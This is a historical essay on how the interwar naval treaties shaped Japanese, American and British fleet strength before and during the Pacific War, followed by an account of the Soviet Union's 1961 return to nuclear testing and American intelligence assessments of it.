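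In late 1938 the navy began designing an even bigger ship, of about 90,000 tons with at least six 20-inch guns, according to The National Interest's *A-150 Super Yamato-Class*. Japan never built it. As before, the navy reasoned that if the United States could build three ships for every Japanese one, each Japanese ship had to be far stronger.

The two finished ships, Yamato and Musashi, never fought an American battleship, and American carrier aircraft sank both. The U.S. Naval Institute history judges that Japan wasted money on the class. It argues that a fixation on ratios and one decisive battle also led the navy to neglect intelligence and defence against submarines, which might have saved its merchant fleet. Japan got much more use out of Shokaku and Zuikaku, two large aircraft carriers that it began after the treaties expired. Both joined the fleet a few months before the war and took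 part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

### The navy's forecasts in late 1941

After the war, former Japanese officers set out the navy's calculations in *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*. Most of its figures compare the whole Japanese navy with the whole American navy, including its ships in the Atlantic.

| Date | What the navy compared | Japan against the United States |
|---|---|---|
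| Late 1941 | All ships of both navies | about 7 to 10 |
| Late 1941 | Ships of both navies fit for action | about 7.5 to 10 |
| End of 1941 | Tons under construction or planned | under 320,000 to over 1,900,000 |
| 1943 (forecast) | Both whole navies | about 50% |
| 1944 (forecast) | Both whole navies | 30% or less |

The improvement in the ratio from 7 to 7.5 was partly a guess. The navy knew that 14 of its own vessels, totaling about 60,000 tons, were obsolete, and it assumed that the United States had far more. If Japan had about a million tons of warships, the better ratio would require about 175,000 tons of the American fleet to be obsolete, but the officers gave no list of such ships.

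The forecasts for 1943 and 1944 had a firmer basis. Japan planned to add about 130,000 tons a year until the end of 1944. The navy thought 200,000 would be difficult, and 300,000 was the most it could imagine even if the country used all its resources. The navy estimated American capacity at well over three times Japan's, and at five or six times if the Americans mass-produced warships and converted merchant vessels. If both countries had finished everything they were building or planning at the end of 1941, Japan would have had about 40 percent of American strength. A forecast of 30 percent or less therefore implies that the planners expected the Americans to order many more ships.

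The outlook in the air was worse. The Japanese navy expected to receive 4,000 aircraft in 1942 and 12,000 in 1944, while it expected American factories to produce 47,900 and more than 100,000 in those years. The American figures include army aircraft, which could fight over the sea, whereas Japanese army aircraft generally could not. Even after allowing for the aircraft that the United States would send elsewhere, the navy thought the Americans could replace their losses seven or eight times as fast as Japan could.

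Japan's position looked much better if it counted only the forces that could fight in the Pacific at the start of a war. Its navy had 3,300 operational aircraft and thought the Americans could bring no more than 2,600 against it immediately. Morton judges in *Japan's Decision for War*, a US Army history, that by 1940 Japan's fleet was stronger than the American and British fleets in the Pacific combined. Japan could hold this local lead despite a ratio of 7 to 10 between the whole navies because the United States and Britain had to keep much of their strength in the Atlantic.

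The officers wrote their study knowing how the war had ended, so they might have overstated the navy's foresight. But Japanese leaders' statements in the autumn of 1941 give much the same picture.

### Ships, oil and the decision for war

A government that expects to grow weaker has a reason to fight early, even if its chances are already poor. Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the Naval General Staff, used this reasoning on 6 September 1941 at an Imperial Conference, a meeting of Japan's leaders before the emperor. In his *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*, he warned that by the second half of 1942 American preparations would be so advanced that Japan would find it difficult to oppose them. He therefore argued that if war was unavoidable, Japan should start it soon.

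Nagano thought Japan had a good chance of winning a battle near its own waters, especially with help from land-based aircraft. But he told the conference that such a victory would not end the war, because the Americans would draw on their industry to fight a long one. Japan could not invade the United States or break its will to fight. The best it could do was to seize bases and raw materials quickly and hope that world events went its way.

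He was no more confident two months later, on 4 November, when he told a council of senior officers that Japan had a good chance in the opening campaigns if the war began in early December, but that he could not predict whether it could win several years later. Navy Minister Shimada had said three days earlier that Japan would begin to feel the effects of shortages if the war reached a third year. On 5 November the army's chief of staff, Hajime Sugiyama, listed reasons for not waiting, the first of which was that Japan could not keep pace with the United States in an arms race, especially in aircraft.

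The forecasts made Japan's leaders hurry, but Japan was already close to war for other reasons. Its army had been fighting in China since July 1937, and by the end of 1940 the government was looking to southeast Asia for oil and other materials. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, and Britain and the Dutch government supported the measure. Japan could no longer pay for American oil. According to Wada's *Japanese Perspective of Total War*, Japan produced only 7 percent of the petroleum it needed and had stocks for about two years. Nagano told the emperor that the fleet could fight for only a year and a half on the oil it had.

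The head of the naval staff initially advised dropping the alliance with Germany and Italy and coming to an agreement with Washington, which is good evidence against treating the naval forecasts as the sole cause of the war. But the United States insisted that Japan withdraw from China, and the army would not agree. In October the war minister, Hideki Tojo, refused to consider withdrawal. Prime Minister Konoye resigned and Tojo replaced him.

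The embargo and the decline in Japan's share of naval strength together weakened Japan's position with every month of delay, because it was burning fuel it could not replace while American shipyards kept working. Without the embargo, Japan could have gone on negotiating despite the naval decline. If oil had been the only problem, it would still have run short but could have waited longer before deciding. In his September statement, Nagano put oil first and American preparations second. By Morton's account, both services feared that American naval superiority and reinforcements in the Philippines would make the plan extremely hazardous by March 1942. The weather also favoured an early start, and the army wanted to finish in the south by spring in case the Soviet Union attacked in Manchuria.

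Some of Japan's leaders doubted that it had to fight. On 30 November, with the ships for Pearl Harbor already at sea, Konoye asked why Japan could not carry on "with broken economic relations but without war". Tojo answered that this would lead to gradual impoverishment. He and his supporters expected the United States to accept a settlement once Japan held southeast Asia behind a strong line of defences. Yamamoto, who had planned the Pearl Harbor attack, had warned that Japan could not win even by taking Hawaii and San Francisco, and would have to dictate terms in the White House. The case for striking early depended on the United States accepting a settlement, and the attack on Pearl Harbor made that much less likely.

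### Six months of victories

At first the war went as well as the navy had predicted. By early March 1942 Japan had nearly completed its conquests in southeast Asia, including the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Then in June it lost four large carriers at the Battle of Midway, and the army's chief of operations wrote in his diary that supremacy in the Pacific was gone. The Americans landed on Guadalcanal in August, earlier than Japan's high command had expected a major counterattack, and Japan abandoned the island the following February.

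Japan's advantage lasted about six months and ended at Midway, before most of the new American ships arrived. The three American carriers in that battle had all been in service before Pearl Harbor. The raid had also done less lasting damage to the American battle line than people often suppose. Zimm counts 17 American battleships before the attack, which sank five and damaged three. The damaged ships were back within four months, and by the second half of 1942 the Americans could have sent 15 battleships against Japan's 11. They kept most of the older ones out of the fighting, partly because they were short of oil tankers.

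It is also hard to credit the early victories to Japan's withdrawal from the treaties. The carriers Shokaku and Zuikaku helped, as did carriers converted from other ships. But Japan won mainly with ships it already had, against enemies who were also committed to a war in Europe. If it had stayed in the treaties, it could have attacked the same enemies with a somewhat smaller fleet, and the absence of the Yamato-class battleships would have made little difference in the first months.

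The loss to Japan is easier to see. It gave up a binding limit on American shipbuilding, which was worth more to it than anything its own shipyards could produce, as Tomosaburo Kato had understood in 1921. Kanji Kato had called 60 percent of American strength an unbearable humiliation, but by late 1941 the navy expected to have only 30 percent within three years. Japan's withdrawal did not cause all of this decline, since the war in Europe would probably have driven the United States past the old limits anyway.

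## How the United States and Britain rebuilt their fleets

The naval treaties allowed the United States a total of about 1,186,000 tons of warships. At the end of 1933 it had 372 ships totaling 1,038,660 tons, but most of them were old. The treaties classed a large surface ship as over age after about 20 years, a destroyer after 16 and a submarine after 13. By that standard, the U.S. Naval Institute (1966) counted only 84 modern American ships, totaling 708,550 tons. This was 60 percent of the American limit and less than the roughly 763,000 tons allowed to Japan.

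### Why the American fleet grew old

The Washington Treaty caused part of this weakness. Under it the United States scrapped about thirty battleships and battlecruisers, at least eleven of them unfinished. But neither treaty stopped the country from replacing worn-out destroyers and submarines. The modern fleet was nearly 480,000 tons below the limits because Congress approved few new ships and presidents requested few.

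*The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944* (Walsh, 1944) lists the naval vessels that each power laid down or paid for between the Washington conference and the start of 1929. Japan had 125, France 119, Italy 82 and Britain 74. The United States had 11, not counting river gunboats. Senator David Walsh had argued for more ships at the time and later chaired the Senate's Naval Affairs Committee.

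The list exaggerates the gap because it counts a small submarine and a 10,000-ton cruiser as one vessel each. Britain ranks fourth on it, but laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage in these years as the American and Japanese navies combined, according to the U.S. Naval Institute history of the treaties. The United States also had less need to build because it began the decade with a large stock of nearly new destroyers and submarines from the First World War. But Walsh warned the Senate in 1930 that all but 16 of the destroyers and all but 17 of the submarines would be over age by the end of 1936.

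Congress was slow to build up the navy. It authorised eight heavy cruisers in the mid-1920s but at first paid for only two. In 1930 Walsh asked the Senate to declare support for building up to the new London limits, but it refused, although the treaty's supporters promised publicly to help. Two years later the Senate passed a bill to build the navy up to treaty strength, by 44 votes to 21, but the House did not act on it. The navy then had two full-sized aircraft carriers, whose official tonnage used about half of its carrier allowance. The U.S. Naval Institute (1938) counted only five laws authorising new warships in the nineteen years before July 1938.

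### The building laws

President Roosevelt's first money for ships came from outside the naval budget. In June 1933 he took $238 million from a public works fund, which Congress had created to provide jobs during the Depression, and used it to start building 32 warships.

In March 1934 Congress passed the Vinson-Trammell Act, which set the navy's official size at the treaty limits and let the president replace ships as they became over age (U.S. Congress, 1934). It authorised a carrier of about 15,000 tons, 99,200 tons of destroyers and 35,530 tons of submarines. *The New Deal Yard, 1933*, a history of the Brooklyn Navy Yard, puts this at 65 destroyers, 30 submarines and one carrier, which the navy was to start within three years and finish by 1942. Six cruisers left over from a 1929 law brought the total to 102 ships.

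The act supplied no money, since Congress authorises ships in one law and pays for them in others. Roosevelt (1934), in *Statement Regarding the Signing of the Vinson Navy Bill*, stressed that it was "not a law for the construction of a single additional United States warship". Congress did later provide the money, and by 1937 the navy had three carriers, ten cruisers and 41 destroyers under construction, according to the encyclopedia entry *The Vinson‐Trammel Act*.

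The U.S. Congress (1938) first authorised a fleet above the old treaty limits on 17 May 1938, more than three years after Japan gave notice that it would withdraw and 16 months after the limits expired. Even then, 28 senators and 100 representatives voted against the bill. Opponents in the Senate wanted concrete evidence that anyone might attack the United States, and some wanted a balanced budget first.

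Congress lost these doubts when France collapsed. Roosevelt signed the *Naval Expansion Act, 14 June 1940* (U.S. Congress, 1940) on the day German troops entered Paris. Three days later Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the navy, asked for another four billion dollars (Berg and McBride, *United States Begins Building a Two-Ocean Navy*, 2023). Congress responded by passing the *Naval Expansion Act, 19 July 1940* (U.S. Congress, 1940), usually called the Two-Ocean Navy Act.

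| Law | Tons added | Authorised fleet afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| March 1934 | none above the treaty limits | 1,186,000 |
| May 1938 | 295,000 | 1,557,000 |
| June 1940 | 167,000 | 1,724,000 |
| July 1940 | 1,325,000 | 3,049,000 |
| 1941 | 150,000 | 3,199,000 |
| 1942 (two laws) | 2,100,000 | 5,299,000 |

These figures cover battleships, carriers, cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The 1938 law started from a base about 76,000 tons above the treaty limits, apparently because Congress had amended the 1934 act in 1936. Its increase includes 30,000 tons that applied only if the president decided to build battleships of more than 35,000 tons. The July 1940 law raised the authorised fleet by 77 percent, more than the 70 percent historians usually give. It added as much tonnage as the Japanese navy planned to build in ten years.

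The July 1940 act also provided up to $150 million to equip shipyards, $65 million for gun and munitions plants and $35 million for armour plants. An earlier law, of 28 June, let the navy pay contractors in advance, skip competitive bidding and put its orders ahead of private and export work.

The United States had paid extra to keep some spare shipyard capacity when it was building few warships. The 1934 act required the navy to build every other ship in its own yards unless the president found that doing so was against the public interest. Carl Vinson, the congressman behind the act, admitted that private yards would build the ships "a great deal cheaper", but he wanted the navy yards as a check on private prices. Naval officials had told Congress in the 1920s that a navy yard needed much more capacity than peacetime work required because it had to be ready for war. The 1938 law likewise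 required the navy to build enough ships on the Pacific coast to keep yards there in business.

### From authorisation to a finished ship

An American battleship took about three and a half years to build. Builders laid the keel of North Carolina, the first since the building holiday, in October 1937, and the ship joined the fleet in April 1941. Carriers took less time once they were funded. The navy ordered Essex, the first of a new class, in July 1940, and it entered service on 31 December 1942. Large ships funded by the 1940 laws therefore could not be ready in time for Pearl Harbor.

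The Americans and the British still had new battleships at sea before Japan did. Britain's King George V and Prince of Wales both fought Bismarck in May 1941, seven months before Yamato entered service. Japan had given notice, so everyone knew when the building holiday would end. All three navies began new battleships in 1937, but Yamato was much bigger and took longer to build.

According to Berg and McBride, American naval forces could not protect Atlantic shipping from German submarines through 1942 and did not gain the upper hand in both oceans until early 1943. After that, the difference in output was very large. *United States Navy at War* (King 1945), the final report of the admiral who commanded the fleet, gives these totals for the war.

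| Type of ship | US completed after Pearl Harbor | US lost | Japan had in all, old and new | Japan lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | 8 | 2 | 12 | 11 |
| Aircraft carriers | 27 | 5 | 26 | 20 |
| Escort carriers | 110 | 6 | not listed separately | not listed separately |
| Cruisers | 48 | 10 | 43 | 38 |
| Submarines | 203 | 52 | not listed separately | not listed separately |

Most of these American ships arrived in time to fight. The yards had delivered 23 carriers, 102 escort carriers, 39 cruisers, 179 submarines and all eight battleships before March 1945, calculated by subtracting the later completions that King lists separately. The United States completed more carriers after Pearl Harbor than Japan had during the entire war.

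Crews had to grow as fast as the fleet. The US Navy and Marine Corps had about 134,000 people in June 1938. By May 1944, they and the Coast Guard together had 3.4 million.

### What the building holiday did to British industry

Britain found it harder to turn money into ships. Many shipyards can build a hull, but few firms can make armour 15 inches thick, a barrel for a 14-inch gun, or the revolving mounting that carries, aims and loads several such guns. Navies bought all three mainly for battleships. After Nelson and Rodney, the two battleships that the Washington Treaty let Britain build, British firms had no new battleship to work on for about a decade.

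A few Sheffield steel companies, including Cammell Laird, Hadfields and John Brown, made most of Britain's armour plate and heavy gun forgings. *Continuity and Change in the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1919-1930* describes them as among the businesses that suffered most after the First World War. Between 1925 and 1935 several private warship builders also failed or merged, and the industry closed yards to reduce what looked like surplus capacity. The surviving builders formed a cartel and fixed warship prices. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, tolerated the cartel for years and shut it down only in 1941.

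By 1937 the British government wanted to rearm faster than industry could manage. The worst shortages were in large guns and armour plate, according to *Planning and Profits* (2018), Christopher Miller's book on British naval arms manufacture. Skilled workers were also scarce. Sir Harold Brown, who was trying to convert factories to arms production, hoped to use the empty Beardmore shipyard at Dalmuir on the Clyde. But its equipment had gone before 1933, and machine-tool makers had too many orders to replace it in a reasonable time. *Planning and Profits* notes that Brown's own committee had raised such obstacles years earlier without getting them fixed.

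The treaties were only one cause of this decline. *An examination of the decline of shipbuilding* (Paxton, 2017) finds that British shipbuilding was already declining before 1914. Between the wars it also faced foreign competition, new technology and too many yards for the available merchant work. Without the treaties, the Treasury would still have opposed new warships, and merchant owners would still have ordered few vessels. But a merchant boom would have done little for armour mills and gun factories, because they needed naval orders and the building holiday banned the largest of these.

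In the thesis *Planning and Profits*, later developed into a book, Miller (2015) blames slow rearmament mostly on the Cabinet. After Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, the government's supply planners studied what industry could produce and warned where it would fall short. Ministers did not act on this advice early enough, so warships took longer to build and cost more than necessary. In the mid-1930s successive finance ministers argued that industry could not meet the armed services' timetables. This was true only while the government refused to disrupt civilian trade, a policy it abandoned between 1938 and 1940. The government could have kept more firms ready with "educational orders", small contracts that teach a manufacturer to make a weapon before the state needs it in quantity.

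### The King George V class and the 14-inch gun

British designers began work on a new battleship in 1933, because the navy would have to place orders by mid-1936 to lay down ships as soon as the limits expired. They did not know how large its guns could be. Britain wanted a limit of 12 inches, which the Americans would not accept, and the question remained open until October 1935. Naval Gazing explains that this was a serious problem because the British had to design, build and test a new gun in whatever size the powers agreed.

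The 1936 treaty limited battleship guns to 14 inches but let the limit rise to 16 if Japan had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan did not, and the United States redesigned North Carolina to carry 16-inch guns. Britain had laid down King George V and Prince of Wales on 1 January 1937, the first day it could, and was committed to 14-inch guns. These were the smallest on any new battleship of the period except the German Scharnhorst class.

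The weight limit caused a further delay. The original design had twelve guns in three turrets of four. Early in 1936 the designers moved the armoured deck higher to protect more of the ship from bombs, and saved weight by reducing one turret to two guns. The two-gun turret had not yet been designed, so the change delayed the ships by nine months. The extra design work probably also contributed to the ships' turret breakdowns in battle, since Britain had few ordnance designers and they were already overworked.

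It is less clear that Britain would have done better with bigger guns. Naval Gazing concludes that correcting the ships' weaknesses would have delayed them longer than Britain could wait, and that almost any battleship was far better than none. Prince of Wales badly damaged Bismarck despite an untrained crew and faulty turrets. The next design, the larger Lion class, shows the risk of waiting. Britain ordered the first two ships in February 1939 and two more that August, but stopped work on the class in May 1940 for the rest of the war, according to Naval Gazing's *Lion and Vanguard*.

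*Did the Royal Navy Decline between the Two World Wars?* (Maiolo, 2014) calls the British navy's decline a "persistent myth" and points to the Admiralty's efforts to hold back rival navies. The heavy British building of the 1920s supports this view. Miller's *Planning and Profits*, however, describes an "unquestionable decline" in what private industry could make. The two can both be right, because a navy can keep its lead over its rivals while the industry behind it shrinks. The loss shows only when the government wants many new ships at once.

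### What compliance cost

Morison's complaint that the treaties left Guam defenceless is right about the years before 1937. In December 1919, American army and navy planners had recommended fortifying the island and building a first-class naval base there, and the Washington Treaty ended that plan. But the freeze on Pacific bases expired with the treaty, almost five years before Pearl Harbor, and Congress was then free to fund a base. In December 1938 a board of naval officers reported that Guam was practically defenceless and recommended a strong base. The navy asked for only $5 million, to dredge the harbour and build a breakwater, and in February 1939 the House of Representatives struck out even that by 205 votes to 168. Admiral William Leahy, then head of the navy, estimated that it would take $80 million to make Guam hard to capture and about $200 million to make it really safe.

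The tonnage figures don't fit well with Morison's wider claim that the navy would have been readier without any treaties. Congress left 40 percent of its allowance unfilled, so it probably would not have built much more if the allowance had been larger. The best evidence for his claim is the battleships that the United States scrapped in the 1920s, but more ships of that age would not have helped much, because the navy kept most of its old battleships out of the fighting in 1942.

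Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons*, blames the hopes that the treaties encouraged more than the limits themselves. Congress was reluctant to pay for ships that the next agreement might abolish, and British admirals thought it unwise to ask for carriers while politicians expected further cuts. Costlow quotes the historian John H. Maurer, who calls the attempt to preserve the treaty system in the 1930s a "serious strategic blunder". Britain's long wait for a decision on gun size is a clear example of such hopes causing delay. The American cruisers that Congress authorised but did not fund may be another, since the U.S. Naval Institute history suggests that Washington was hoping for a new conference.

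The evidence is weaker for the United States in the 1930s. Both the 1934 and the 1938 laws let the president suspend building if the powers agreed on new limits, and the 1938 law added that the United States "would welcome and support" a conference. Hopes of another treaty had clearly survived Japan's departure. But these clauses exempted ships already under construction, so a new treaty could not have led to the scrapping of unfinished ships, as the 1922 treaty had. In Walsh's account, opponents of the 1938 bill talked about the budget and the lack of any visible threat. If Costlow is right that arms treaties mostly confirm what politicians have already decided, Congress would have spent nearly as little on the navy without them.

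American restraint may also have tempted Japan. Maurer and Maurer (2023) write in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* that Japanese naval leaders came to think American wealth would matter little if American politicians would not spend it on ships. Roosevelt seemed to prove them right at first by holding back in the hope that Japan would return to negotiations. This explanation fits 1937 well, when the United States was free to exceed the limits but did not. It fits Japan's decision to leave less well, because that came nine months after the Vinson-Trammell Act. Berg and McBride think the new American ships increased Japan's worries, because Japan was approaching its own limits just as the Americans began building up to theirs.

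The argument is stronger for 1941. Nagano and his colleagues wanted to strike early because the United States had ordered many ships and few had arrived. If Congress had passed its 1940 laws in 1937, many of those ships would already have been in service. Japan might have seen no chance of winning, or might have felt the same pressure to strike a few years sooner.

John Kuehn and Roger Dingman see a benefit in the limits. Kuehn studied the General Board, the senior officers who advised the American navy on ship design, and Dingman adopts his conclusions in the U.S. Naval Institute history. Without fortified bases in the western Pacific, a fleet had to bring its own air power and travel much farther between refuellings. In 1925 the head of the navy, Admiral Edward Eberle, recommended more carrier aviation and longer-range submarines to make up for the missing bases. By the mid-1930s new American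 carriers and submarines had twice the range of their predecessors. During the war, by King's conservative estimate, submarines sank nearly two-thirds of the merchant shipping Japan lost.

The freeze on bases explains this better than the tonnage limits do, since the Americans were well below most of those limits. The navy was also slow to put carriers first. The 1938 law allotted up to 135,000 tons to battleships and 40,000 to carriers, and the July 1940 law allotted 385,000 tons to battleships and 200,000 to carriers. Congress first authorised a large programme without battleships in July 1942, and it included 500,000 tons of carriers. Berg and McBride argue that Roosevelt and most admirals still measured naval power in battleships, and that this slowed preparations for war in the air and under the sea.

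The other navies drew different lessons from the same treaties. Dingman finds that the limits made British admirals more conservative and too reliant on battleships and the base at Singapore, while Japanese admirals became fixated on ratios. The treaties gave the Americans a problem that new ideas could help solve, but American officers still had to come up with those ideas.

### Who was ahead in 1936, 1941 and 1944

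At the end of 1936 the United States and Britain each had a larger fleet than Japan. Walsh's claim that every other great power had "a decided advantage" over the United States is too strong, because the Americans kept their lead in battleships and total tonnage. Japan did have more cruisers in service than the United States, and newer small ships. In a war near its own coast, against an American fleet with no forward base and many old destroyers, Japan might well have had the better chance of winning. The Americans could have removed much of this advantage without exceeding any treaty limit.

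In December 1941 Japan still had a smaller navy than the United States, but it was ahead in the Pacific because the Americans and the British had to keep large forces in the Atlantic. Britain sent Prince of Wales to Singapore, and Japan sank it within days of the war's start. Japan's lead depended on ships already in service, but American yards were building far more new ones than Japanese yards were.

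By 1944 American yards had replaced the navy's losses in carriers, cruisers and submarines several times over, while Japan could not replace its own. Congress had authorised a permanent fleet more than four times the old treaty limit. Britain had finished all five King George V class battleships and still had four of them.

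## The Soviet return to nuclear testing in 1961

In 1961 the Soviet Union gave two days' notice that it would resume nuclear testing, whereas Japan's rivals had two years' notice that the naval limits would end. By early November the Soviet Union had exploded about 45 bombs. This gave it a large head start in testing, but the United States had been ahead in warhead design when the moratorium began, so the Soviet Union had to catch up before it could gain a lead.

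### What each side expected to lose from a halt

In March 1958, seven months before the moratorium, a working group advised the National Security Council, the US president's main forum for defence and foreign policy, on what each side would lose if testing stopped. Its chairman, Hans Bethe, was a Cornell physicist who had worked on the first atomic bombs. The group judged warheads largely by their yield, the size of the explosion, relative to their weight. If a country can get the same yield from a lighter warhead, it can send the warhead farther or use a smaller missile.

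The group expected the United States to be ahead in nearly every weight class by the end of 1958. If both countries kept testing, it expected the Soviet Union to improve faster, because American designers were already close to the practical limit for heavy warheads. Eventually both countries would reach about the same level. On this reasoning, a halt favoured the United States because it would preserve the American lead.

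However, the United States also needed more from its warheads. Its submarine missiles had to fly twice as far as Soviet ones for similar coverage, and the Soviet Union's long-range missiles could carry heavier loads. Small battlefield weapons were probably also more valuable to the Americans, because the Soviet bloc had more soldiers. The group thought that by the end of 1958 the Soviet Union would have warheads for most of its major military needs, while the United States would still want much better light ones. A halt could therefore leave the Americans with better designs but also more reason to keep improving them.

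Bethe's group could not agree whether a halt would be a net military advantage. It had not had time to study how either side might compensate, for example by building better missiles.

Three years later, the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing (1961), led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, expected the United States to keep some of its lead for a while if neither country tested. If both resumed, they would probably reach the same general level fairly soon. The Soviet Union could take the lead in as little as three or four years if it tested extensively in secret while the United States did not test. The Soviet Union thus had something to gain from a return to testing even if the United States immediately did the same.

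### From the Vienna summit to the first explosion

By April 1961 the Geneva talks on a permanent test ban were making no progress. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks records that John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, thought the Soviet negotiators meant to avoid an early agreement. They wanted a three-member body, in which the Soviet Union would have a veto, to run the inspection system. Kennedy told Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in June that the Senate would never accept this.

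According to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), Khrushchev complained to McCloy at the end of July that his scientists in particular were pushing him hard to resume testing, and that the Berlin crisis had made them harder to refuse. They wanted a 100-megaton bomb, equal to 100 million tons of TNT. He claimed that they already had rockets to lift it but needed to test the bomb. Khrushchev said he had cheered them up by predicting that the United States would resume testing first, which would free them to do the same.

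The prediction was reasonable. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had been pressing for tests since February, and in early August Kennedy wrote to the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that he was not very hopeful of waiting much beyond the end of the year. In *Memorandum from Bundy to President Kennedy* (Bundy, 1961), the president's national security adviser wrote that nobody saw much net advantage in testing before then. He saw the real choice as between early 1962 and a year or two later. He also reported that George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, thought the Russians were "champing at the bit" for the Americans to go first.

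East Germany closed the border in Berlin in mid-August. On 28 August the American negotiator in Geneva offered new terms for a treaty, and the Soviet Union warned aircraft to stay out of an area over Siberia. The Soviet government announced on 30 August that it would resume testing and exploded the first bomb on 1 September.

Ogle's account records 45 explosions in 65 days. Fourteen were larger than a megaton. The biggest, on 30 October, remains the largest bomb any country has exploded. Its yield is now usually given as about 50 megatons, though American estimates ranged from 58 to 63. American figures for the individual tests imply a total of roughly 115 to 135 megatons, of which the two largest explosions account for 83.

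A week after the Soviet announcement, American intelligence agencies judged in *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961) that Soviet designers had growing technical reasons to test, the most urgent probably being missile defence. In the spring, Soviet leaders had probably expected the Americans to resume testing and take the blame. By July or August, an American resumption looked unlikely soon. Meanwhile, the Western powers were standing firm over Berlin, and other displays of Soviet strength, including an air show and a larger defence budget, had not moved them.

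The analysts concluded that Khrushchev resumed testing partly to frighten the West into concessions. They inferred this from Soviet behaviour, but it fits well with what Khrushchev had told McCloy. It also helps explain why the Soviets tested a 50-megaton bomb, which was easier to use as a threat than as a weapon. The analysts thought it very unlikely that any new design could reach Soviet forces within the next few months, so the tests could affect the Berlin crisis only through the fear they caused.

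### Secret preparation

Preparing to test did not break any promise for the Soviet Union, since the moratorium covered only explosions. Kennedy nevertheless felt deceived. In February 1962 he spoke of a "secretly prepared and massive series" conducted while the two countries were still negotiating (Kennedy 1962, *The President's News Conference*).

The pace of the series is good evidence that preparations began well before the announcement, since a government cannot assemble dozens of devices, and the aircraft and instruments to test them, in two days. The September intelligence estimate put the Soviet decision in late July, but added that work at the test sites had been going on "for many months". If both dates are right, the Soviet Union prepared to test before it decided to. This would make sense if it expected the Americans to resume and did not want to be caught unprepared.

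It is harder to establish how much of this was recognised by American intelligence at the time. In July 1961 Panofsky's panel reported some suspicious activity but thought other technical work could explain it equally well. The following February the new head of the CIA, John McCone, told the National Security Council (1962) that Soviet aircraft were making movements similar to some that had preceded the 1961 series. Analysts had therefore linked the earlier flights to the tests by then, but they may have done so only after the tests.

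The Defense Department sent the president its own list of desired tests on 20 September, almost three weeks into the Soviet series. Even then, it had not anticipated the rate of Soviet testing, as its officials acknowledged in a meeting later that autumn (*Memorandum of Conversation*).

### Suspicions of secret tests

Secret explosions during the moratorium would have been much more serious, and many Americans suspected them. The Spectator's *Test Case* (July 1961) described a series of apparently official leaks to American newspapers. The columnist Joseph Alsop had summarised the charge that the Soviet Union had been secretly testing all along, using methods that muffled the shock waves from underground explosions. The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, said publicly that the Soviet Union had tested underground steadily since the moratorium began.

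Kennedy had asked Panofsky's panel whether the Soviet Union had been testing in secret, and the panel answered, "We do not know". It said the Soviet Union could have exploded bombs underground without American intelligence seeing any sign of it. A few tests in the kiloton range would very likely escape notice. Larger tests, even up to a megaton, were also possible, but they would cost more, the designers would learn less from them, and they would be more likely to be discovered.

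Officials drew different conclusions from the same lack of evidence. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research, wrote in *Letter From the Director of Defense Research and Engineering* (Brown, 1961) that it was prudent to assume the Soviet Union might have been testing. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and his colleague Carson Mark did not believe it had. Mark added that tests small enough to hide could not have made an important difference to Soviet strategic weapons.

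The National Security Council took up the argument on 8 August. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the Chiefs' main worry was how little they knew about Soviet weapons and what the Soviet Union might have done since 1958. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, replied that American intelligence knew much more about the Soviet stockpile than Lemnitzer supposed. But Dulles had told the White House a few days earlier that he had nothing important to add to the panel's findings on secret tests.

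Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, noticed that weapons scientists from the Livermore laboratory, who had once stressed how easily the Soviet Union could hide tests in underground cavities, now insisted that underground testing would not be good enough for the United States. These claims were hard to reconcile, though both could be true if small hidden tests were useful but large open ones were much more so. In that case, secret testing was a smaller danger than the scientists had suggested.

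Later evidence counts against a large hidden Soviet test programme. Bethe's analysts found that three of the big explosions in 1961 seemed to be trials of weapons designed by 1958, and a fourth closely resembled a bomb tested that year. A country that had been testing steadily in secret would have had less need to test such old designs. The Soviet Union might still have hidden a few small explosions. American instruments detected a Soviet underground test on 2 February 1962, according to White House minutes (1962), but this does not show that they would have detected smaller ones.

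The most telling statement on Soviet cheating came in 1985 from John Foster, a Livermore scientist who had urged Kennedy in August 1961 to resume testing at once. In his foreword to Ogle's history, he wrote that neither country tested between the Soviet explosions of early November 1958 and 1 September 1961. He had strong reasons to mention Soviet cheating if he still believed in it, and he warned in the same foreword that the Soviets could prepare tests in secret.

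### What Bethe's group found

Bethe also led the group of weapons scientists who studied the 1961 series. They estimated each bomb's yield and weight from radioactive debris that aircraft had collected and from the sound and shock waves of the explosions. The head of the CIA later put the error at 20 to 30 percent for yields above 100 kilotons and at 40 to 100 percent for smaller ones.

The Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group (1962) reported in January that the tests showed a "highly sophisticated" technology. Twelve had yields of between 1.5 and about 5 megatons, and the Soviet Union could now get such yields from lighter weapons. The group thought this might be connected with new missiles. At least two of these twelve bombs were modest but significant improvements on ones tested in 1958. Three others, which left debris quite unlike the rest, were harder to interpret, as was a 25-megaton bomb.

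The group thought the big tests should have given Soviet scientists a very solid understanding of hydrogen bombs. It also found that the Soviets were more interested in small weapons, perhaps for the battlefield. But the Soviet Union had tested no light hydrogen bombs comparable to the best American ones and would need more tests to match them. The American government has kept most of the group's weight estimates secret, along with nearly everything the group wrote about the 58-megaton bomb.

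Fuller figures come from a July 1963 briefing by the head of the CIA, *DCI Briefing to Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1963). It gives the yield per pound that each country could achieve before and after the tests of 1961 and 1962. Multiplying by the weight gives the following yields in megatons:

| Warhead weight | US before 1961 | Soviet before 1961 | US after 1962 | Soviet after 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
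| 600 lb | 1.2 (not demonstrated until 1962) | 0.24 | 1.2 | 0.39 |
| 2,000 lb | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
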